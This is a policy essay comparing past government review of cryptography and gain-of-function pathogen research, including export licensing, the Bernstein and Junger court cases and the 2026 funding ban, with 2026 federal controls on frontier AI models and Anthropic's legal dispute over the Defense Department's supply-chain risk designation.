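In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that authors at its upcoming symposium on cryptography might be breaking arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that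 Meyer had acted on his own.

Hellman had already tried to keep out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which areas of research to avoid. AI developers have a similar problem because the threshold for covered frontier models is classified. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend him, but warned that the university could not go to jail for him. The lawyer also thought a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor, so Hellman presented his students' papers at the symposium in October while they stood beside him on the stage. The government took no action.

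That same month the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office imposed an order under the Invention Secrecy Act and threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles. It did not tell him why, how long the order would last, or how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Their lawyers traced it to the NSA, according to *Data Privacy*, an account of the case in *Reason* magazine. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October. Publicity probably helped, since most secrecy orders last much longer.

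### Sending papers to the NSA

An internal panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or persuade researchers to cooperate. He first sought a law resembling the Atomic Energy Act, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to give the military more control, so he turned to cooperation. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, a university association, set up a study group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's own general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because none of them had obtained a security clearance for the work and they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

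Under the proposed system, an author would send a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and, "to the extent feasible", explain any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could decline to take part or ignore the advice. As written, this procedure was fairer than the one Executive Order 14409 gives AI developers, since the order requires no explanation and provides no appeal.

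Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. David Sacks also argued that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review when he opposed Trump's draft order in May 2026. The government never made the review of cryptography papers compulsory, but by the 1990s it was requiring people to get export licences before posting code online.

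By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found that two had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the agency had made only a few requests for changes, with no apparent long-term chilling effect on research.

The NSA was less happy with the arrangement. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and that it was dangerous to review a paper for security while a journal was already considering it. The worry was reasonable because researchers talk about their results long before they publish them. After *Scientific American* described the RSA encryption system in August 1977, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received 7,000 letters requesting the technical report.

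Accounts differ on when the system ended. The National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996, while Inman recalled that it lasted a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Both may be right, if the procedure remained available after most authors had stopped using it. Wallerstein noted in 1982 that the field was unusual. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject thoroughly and rarely saw a paper that troubled it. Once banks, software companies and thousands of programmers took up cryptography, the agency could no longer rely on knowing everyone in the field.

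Frontier AI still has few enough developers for voluntary review. But any new frontier model may worry officials, whereas about one in 23 cryptography papers did. A company also loses far more by stopping a finished product than a professor does by changing a paragraph.

### Conditions on research money

The government also influenced research through grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, though it would not accept a negative recommendation without reasons. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA. He wrote that open publication of the likely results would seriously damage national security, and suggested that they discuss NSA funding instead. Adleman protested because he feared that his work would be classified.

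The foundation paid for his research after all, but on condition that he report any results that might need classification and hold them back for up to 60 days while the government decided. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a version it could accept. A researcher could therefore be free to ignore the NSA's advice about a paper but still be required by a grant to delay publishing it. AI developers with federal contracts may likewise have less freedom than the text of a voluntary framework suggests.

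An obvious weakness of reviewing research before it is done is that reviewers may not foresee the results. The NSA had approved an earlier proposal from Rivest, who then used the money to develop RSA. In its internal history, the agency complains that his wording was too general for it to spot the threat.

### Encryption as a munition

Export controls had much more force than voluntary review. For decades the State Department kept almost all encryption on the US Munitions List, treating it as a weapon. Exporters needed a licence, and courts could not review the decision to list an item. The NSA advised on which products belonged on the list and on the security risk of particular exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Export Controls*.

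As a general policy, the State Department allowed companies to export commercial encryption with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need more than two years to try every 56-bit key, because there are 65,536 times as many, and about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key.

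Companies knew this limit and could design products to meet it, which suited the government because it wanted exported encryption to be weak. But software companies complained that making separate products for Americans and foreigners was impractical. So the export limit could weaken the encryption Americans bought, even though no law restricted the use of strong encryption inside the United States.

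### Executive Order 13026

President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's in Executive Order 13026 of 15 November 1996, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996). The move was partly a concession to business, but he attached conditions that kept many of the old restrictions. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an existing declaration of national emergency.

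The export law of 1979 required officials to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get a comparable product from another country. Clinton exempted encryption from those provisions. He declared that officials could not discuss foreign availability in public, or defend their view of it in court, without exposing government secrets. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability but did not have to act on it.

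The secret was presumably how good the foreign encryption programs were, since anyone could buy one in a shop abroad. If officials had admitted in court that a certain Swiss product was much weaker than an American one, users of the Swiss product would have learned that the NSA could probably read their messages. But the rule deprived exporters of their best argument, that a ban was pointless because foreigners already had the same thing. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 when it showed that other models could find the same flaws.

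Clinton also directed officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity", regardless of any information it might convey, and not to treat it as "technology" under export law. He gave a vote on export decisions to the Justice Department, which wanted police to be able to read intercepted messages. Like Trump's 2026 order, Clinton's included a disclaimer that it created no rights enforceable in court. Judge Marilyn Patel of the federal court in San Francisco later found no statutory basis for challenging the order, but she ruled on constitutional objections to the regulations that carried it out.

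The administration used its new export licences to encourage companies to build in key recovery, which lets a third party decrypt a message for the police. Congress had not required key recovery, so the administration offered better export terms to companies that agreed to include it.

| Date | What companies could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Generally keys of up to 40 bits | State Department controls |
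| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys | A promise to develop key recovery within two years |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys, and longer ones for insurers, health companies and some others | A one-time review, with no promise about key recovery |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length for most users outside government | A one-time technical review, and no exports to seven countries listed as supporting terrorism |
| October 2000 | Keys of any length for government users too, in 23 countries | In general, no 30-day wait |

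The technical review replaced a licence for each sale with one examination of the product. A bill in Congress described such a review as a check that the product works as represented. An exporter had to wait 30 days after submitting a request. The rules of October 2000 generally dropped this wait for exports to the European Union and several other countries. The exporter knew when the 30 days began, whereas a developer under Order 14409 may not know when its period begins.

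The NSA kept its influence on export decisions after encryption products moved to Commerce's control. The National Research Council described it in 1996 as a strong adviser to both the State and Commerce departments, and Clinton's order let the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, examine every licence application for the encryption products he had transferred. The government also told a court that, on the NSA's recommendation, it controlled encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does".

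### Bernstein and the right to publish code

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code fills fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to make a political point about export rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn a piece of data into a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd, and Snuffle shows how to turn a hash function into an encryption system.

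Bernstein sent his work to the State Department in June 1992, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials answered that he needed an arms-export licence to publish his code, a set of instructions in English, and his academic paper. He sued in February 1995. Four months later the department clarified that the paper was exempt.

Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech. She then struck down the State Department's rules that December and the Commerce Department's replacements in August 1997. The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 two of the three appeal judges agreed with her. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the main opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

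Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which other programmers can read. Another program then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer carries out. The government argued that it could license source code because the code makes a machine do something. Fletcher replied that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as economists use graphs. She added that speech does not lose its protection because it also has a practical function. Otherwise, she reasoned, the government could restrain ordinary speech once computers could obey spoken commands. Computers can now do this, which makes this part of her opinion more relevant than it was in 1999.

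Fletcher then tested the licensing scheme against *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case. Under *Freedman*, officials who require advance permission for speech must decide within a short, fixed time, a judge must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the speech should be stopped. The encryption rules failed the first two requirements, so she did not need to decide whether the third applied. Commerce had to settle an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An internal appeal had to end only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. Officials also had almost unlimited discretion, because the test for a licence was whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy.

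Fletcher also cited evidence that the rules discouraged criticism. Software vendors had told the National Research Council that they were at the mercy of the export regulators and so had good reason not to voice their complaints. A source similarly attributed AI companies' cooperation in 2026 to their wish to stay in the government's good graces.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought most people who obtain encryption code want to use it to protect their messages, not to read the code, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but would not have struck them down for everyone. Nelson was surely right about ordinary users, but Bernstein had filed extensive expert evidence that cryptographers communicate in source code, and the government had offered no evidence to contradict it.

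On 30 September 1999 a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the May opinion in Bernstein's favour. Lawyers can still quote its reasoning, but courts do not have to follow it. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its regulations and the court sent the case back to Patel. In February 2000 Commerce reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code on the internet, more than seven years after he first asked.

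Bernstein continued the case because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. Patel dismissed it in 2003, ruling that he lacked standing, meaning he had no sufficient injury of his own, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. By then the Bush administration had promised not to enforce parts of the regulations, as OODA Loop's *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* reported. The government had again avoided a final ruling by giving the plaintiff much of what he wanted.

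### Junger and the printed page

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. The ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* recounts that he wanted to put some encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work, and worried that export rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software.

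The distinction between print and electronic text had some logic, since a buyer can run a file immediately but has to type or scan a page. It was of little use against a determined foreign government, which could have someone type in the code. A court in Washington had nonetheless accepted the distinction in *Karn v. Department of State*, after the State Department allowed the export of a book of encryption code but refused a diskette containing the same code. Philip Karn argued that the material was already widely available abroad, but the judge regarded this as a foreign policy dispute that courts should stay out of.

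Junger lost in the trial court, which considered encryption code "inherently functional". On 4 April 2000 the federal appeals court that covers Ohio reversed that decision. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

*Junger v. Daley* still stands, so it is a better precedent than *Bernstein*, but it decides less. Judge Martin did not find the export rules unconstitutional. He wrote that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would directly reduce it. Commerce had changed its regulations after oral argument, so he sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether Junger could challenge the new ones.

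### Why the government gave way

Businesses were pressing for looser export rules well before the appeal judges ruled. Commerce eased the rules for banks in 1997, and for insurers, health companies and online merchants in 1998. Each group needed strong encryption for its customers and could explain that need to politicians. By 1999 a bill to free most encryption exports had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half its members. The administration opposed the bill, and two House committees rewrote it to allow strict controls. It never became law, but officials could see that Congress might act if they did not.

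The availability of encryption abroad strengthened the commercial case against export controls. A ban on American encryption exports would cost American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreign buyers who could get it elsewhere. The government never accepted this as a legal argument, but its policy became harder to defend as foreign products improved.

It is hard to say how much the courts contributed. The administration announced its main retreat in September 1999, four months after Fletcher's opinion, while its request for a rehearing was pending. Fear of losing again may explain why the rules of January 2000 gave more freedom to people publishing source code, as Bernstein wanted to do. That fear is a weaker explanation for the new freedom to sell finished products, which neither he nor Junger had asked for. Commercial pressure was probably the main cause of the change as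 a whole, and litigation was probably an important cause of the part that protected researchers.

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the NSA lost less intelligence than it had projected, because foreigners were slow to adopt strong encryption. He also said that in hindsight he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' secrets, and mentioned the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs. This is one retired official's recollection, and AI may spread faster than encryption did. But the security executives who protested against the Fable 5 shutdown made much the same point, that defenders also lose access to a tool when it is withheld from attackers.

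Hellman changed his mind in the other direction. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that in the 1970s he had followed his ego when he should have tried to understand both sides, and that a documentary about the atomic bomb later made him see how dangerous that was.

### Readable code, model weights and hosted services

An AI developer who objects to a government restriction would naturally start with the rulings for Bernstein and Junger, but both judges relied on the fact that people can read source code. Their reasoning applies well to the developer's training software, which is source code, but less well to model weights. Snuffle takes up fewer than four pages, while a model with a trillion weights, printed at 3,000 numbers to a page, would fill more than 300 million pages, and no programmer could learn the model's methods by reading them. In this respect weights resemble object code, on which Fletcher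 expressly gave no opinion.

A developer could answer that scientists publish weights for other scientists to study, so weights are part of how the field communicates. Fletcher's approach allows for this argument, because she relied on cryptographers' evidence about how they use code. Whether the First Amendment protects weights remains disputed.

Hosted models raise a different difficulty. The encryption rules covered posting software on the internet where foreigners could download it, and the author could not control the copies after that. A customer of Fable 5 receives only the model's answers, not its code or weights. Those answers are often in plain English, which is much closer to ordinary speech than an encryption program is. But the customer may be paying for what the model does, just as Nelson said that people obtain encryption software for what it does.

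The government would struggle to meet the *Freedman* requirements if a court applied them to a case like Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued his directive without going to a judge first, it had no end date, and export law allowed almost no judicial review. A developer would still have to persuade the court that the directive restrained speech, and the government could reply, as it did to Bernstein, that it was regulating the software for its function.

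## Pathogen research and confidential review panels

Some biologists make dangerous viruses more dangerous in the laboratory to learn how the viruses might evolve in nature. This work is a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. An accident could start a pandemic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has paid for much of this work, so officials have controlled it mainly by attaching conditions to grants and asking expert panels which projects to support. They kept much of the panels' work confidential, and their rules mostly did not apply to laboratories that paid for their own research.

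### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

By 2011 two teams with NIH grants had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In nature H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not pass easily between them. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites two sources that describe the experiments as valuable for identifying mutations that could let the virus spread easily between people. The same information might help someone make such a virus.

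Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel of outside experts, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed this on as a request, because the board could only advise. Both journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The experiments did not resume until a year later, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

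Nobody found a workable way to share the details selectively, and a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured eventual publication in full. The board met again in late March to consider revised versions of the papers. In his, Fouchier clarified that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after further changes.

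Dutch officials still insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*, much as American officials had once required one for encryption code. He applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court later upheld the licence requirement, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientific paper needs a licence.

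The request delayed the papers by about half a year and kept none of the main findings secret. It came too late to do much more, since the teams had finished their experiments and Fouchier had already described his at a conference. Federal review of AI models also happens late, because officials have encouraged developers to submit models that are close to release. But developers can still withhold a finished model, which scientists cannot do with work they have already presented.

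### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

Officials next tried to review experiments before they began. Two laboratory accidents in 2014 had added to the pressure for earlier review. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing the bacteria were dead, and researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a government cold room. That autumn the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or easier to spread. NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023).

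The pause lasted until 2017, when HHS introduced a framework for reviewing research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or virulent and that would probably spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. The framework did not cover naturally occurring pathogens, disease surveillance or vaccine production.

If an agency considering a grant reasonably anticipated that the project would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it sent the proposal to an HHS group with expertise in fields such as biosafety, law and ethics. The group applied eight published criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident. The group's recommendation did not bind the funding agency, which made the decision and reported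 it to the group and the White House science office.

The group could review only what an agency sent it, and HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". A dispute over coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, shows why this mattered. Reason (2025) complained that NIH had funded gain-of-function work there during the pause and that the HHS group never examined it afterwards. NIH officials told GAO that the bat viruses fell outside the definition because they had not been shown to infect humans, and that nobody expected the experiments to make them more dangerous. A 2013 study had found a bat coronavirus that could infect human cells, but this is weaker evidence than an infected person. Both positions were arguable, and the decision was made by NIH, which was funding the research.

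The group reviewed only four projects before the framework ended. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the HHS office that coordinated the group, states that the group accepted two bird-flu projects in 2018 with changes. The group found the pathogen-enhancing parts of two others, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed, and NIH did not fund those parts. Reason's description of a panel that allowed almost everything therefore seems unfair. The small number of referrals is a better reason for concern, although few scientists may have been proposing such work.

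### What the reviewers kept confidential

The public learned of the group's first two approvals from *Science*, which reported that they were for bird-flu projects at the Wisconsin and Rotterdam laboratories behind the 2011 dispute. Opponents attacked the secrecy in the *Washington Post*, and officials then publicised the projects but not the risk reviews, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*, which reproduces a later *Science* article.

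Officials also withheld nearly all the reviewers' names. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded this research, told congressional staff in July 2021 that he would share them. The House Oversight Committee (2021) complained that he had not done so two months later. The group's chair, Chris Hassell, was still its only publicly known member in April 2022, according to The Federalist's *Secretive committee on risky virus research should be more open, chair says* (2022). By then, HHS had given House Republicans some of the other names in confidence.

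HHS also did not publish the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria, so GAO's auditors could not tell whether the group had the expertise it needed. Scientists objected too. One biosafety specialist pointed out that laboratories' practices vary widely, so outsiders could not understand how the group judged whether a particular institution was safe enough.

Officials replied that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. They also said that publishing the reviews could reveal applicants' intellectual property and discourage frank criticism. The threats are a good reason to withhold names, but disclosing the number of virologists in a group, or its general reasons for accepting a project, would not identify reviewers. NIH publishes the selection criteria for its ordinary grant reviewers. Intellectual property is a stronger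 reason to keep a rejected proposal secret than to withhold the risk review of a project whose description is already public.

Confidentiality has left basic facts uncertain, including what the group concluded about the 2019 project. GAO reported that the group had found the project acceptable with extra safety measures, while ASPR says on its page that the group found the project's riskiest part unacceptable as proposed. The two agencies may be describing the same advice in different words, but nobody outside government can check.

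GAO recommended in January 2023 that HHS publish non-sensitive information about the group's membership and methods. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and had not published the information as of December 2025. The following month, GAO asked for the outcomes of risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risks and the number of higher-risk projects. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reported that HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed but promised to work on transparency.

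### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

President Biden's science office announced a replacement policy in May 2024. The policy subjected more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Federally funded scientists would need high-level federal approval before trying to make a pathogen more lethal or transmissible. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about the research under review. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that "the transparency is far from transparent".

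Universities spent a year preparing for the new rules, which were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he told officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready, and gave them 120 days to write it.

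Trump also strengthened the penalties. Agencies must write into every life-science grant that obeying the order is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That is a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for up to three times its losses when someone obtains money by false statements. An institution may also lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. A university that depends on NIH funding therefore has to take these contract terms almost as seriously as a criminal law.

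NIH suspended projects in June 2025. The new policy on high-risk pathogen research was due in early September, but the White House did not approve it until 20 July 2026. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that forty projects remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is an odd target for a measure against pandemics because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

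### The funding ban of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that falls into one of seven categories, including making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, and recreating an extinct one. If it is unclear whether a project falls into a banned category, a single new review body will examine it and advise the funding agency, ideally within 90 days.

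| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest experiments | Eligible for HHS money after review | No federal money |
| Reviewers | An HHS group, almost all unnamed | One body for the whole government |
| Force of their advice | The funding agency decides | The funding agency decides on work outside the ban |
| What the public learns | Descriptions of funded projects | A yearly report on recommendations, without sensitive details |
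| Research without federal money | Not covered | Not banned, but institutions that take other federal life-science money must report it |

ASPR says a federally funded research centre will run the review body to protect the body's independence. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed the same type of institution as an outside assessor of AI models. The review body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* promises a "public-facing" body but does not say that the public will see the names. The policy provides no appeal for a scientist whose project the reviewers oppose.

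Lipsitch thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to chill all kinds of infectious-disease research. Allen Segal, the American Society for Microbiology's chief strategy officer, said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, according to its text.

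Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. By early December, they seem to have announced neither. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the suspension will end only when both are in place, so some scientists have been waiting since June 2025 for a review that nobody can yet conduct. A fixed deadline for each review does not help them, because the review period has not started.

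The policy places much lighter limits on AI. It does not ban computer-only research, including the use of models to design new biological agents, unless foreign entities of concern are involved. But it applies once someone seeks federal money to make a banned design in a laboratory. Nextgov reported in *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor the field.

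### Research without federal money

In 2016 the government's biosecurity board recommended considering ways to oversee the riskiest experiments regardless of who paid for them, but HHS limited its 2017 framework to its own grants. White House officials told GAO that they had understood most such research to be federally funded, but could not say how much was privately funded. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that experts found the same gap in the 2024 policy. NIH kept the same approach in a broader biosafety policy it drafted in August 2026, which would bind institutions as a condition of their awards (NIH, 2026).

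Trump told officials in May 2025 to develop a strategy for privately funded research within 180 days, and to propose legislation if they lacked the necessary powers. Yet the July 2026 policy left the subject to a working group. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States requires "additional statutory action". The policy "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to copy its safeguards. It also warned that failing to do so might affect their chances of getting federal money later, which matters little to a company that never plans to apply.

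One older programme does cover private laboratories. By statute, anyone who possesses certain listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must register, accept inspections and let the government check researchers' backgrounds, whoever pays for the work. But the list can lag behind events. CDC did not add the virus that causes Covid-19 during the pandemic's first years, because the paperwork would have slowed testing and treatment. It did add certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus in November 2021, after an institution voluntarily disclosed plans for research that could enhance the Covid-19 virus. Without that disclosure, CDC might have learned of the plans too late.

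Frontier AI developers are in much the same position as a private laboratory. They train their models with money from investors and customers, so officials have no grant to refuse and no application to send to a panel. The nearest substitute is a federal contract. The government could require contractors to submit all their models for review, just as the pathogen policy requires universities to screen all their life-science research. But a developer with millions of paying customers can give up federal contracts more easily than a medical school can give up NIH funding. Officials who wanted to stop Fable 5 in June 2026 used export law, which applied to Anthropic whether or not it took federal money.

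## Constitutional challenges and Anthropic's dispute with the government

No court has decided whether Executive Order 14409, the Fable 5 directive or the request to limit GPT-5.6 was lawful. The closest cases are two lawsuits that Anthropic filed in March 2026, after the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled against it in September.

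### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Defense Department cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to fire.

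In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were in tension, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's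 technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal notices arrived on 4 March and relied on two procurement laws that let the government exclude a supplier. An analysis in Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
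| Origin | The defence authorisation act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocks the designation | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend it |
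| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | Set aside | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that under the 2018 law a company has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March, claiming in each that Hegseth had exceeded the statute, punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing.

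### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, first considered retaliation. A plaintiff has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then loses unless it proves it would have done the same anyway.

Officials themselves had supplied most of the evidence of motive. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Under Secretary Emil Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Lin did not believe the government's argument that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. The restrictions had been in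 place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and on the day Anthropic received its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the department's own NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

Lin also found that the department should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply, because an early reply would have corrected Michael's basic mistake in warning that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government eventually stopped arguing otherwise and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each version and decides when to install it, so that risk was not urgent.

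Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that no law supported his ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief on the government's side. His point is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain a ban on unrelated business. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's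 lawyer argued similarly in the other case that the government could simply not buy the model.

### The September ruling against Anthropic

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

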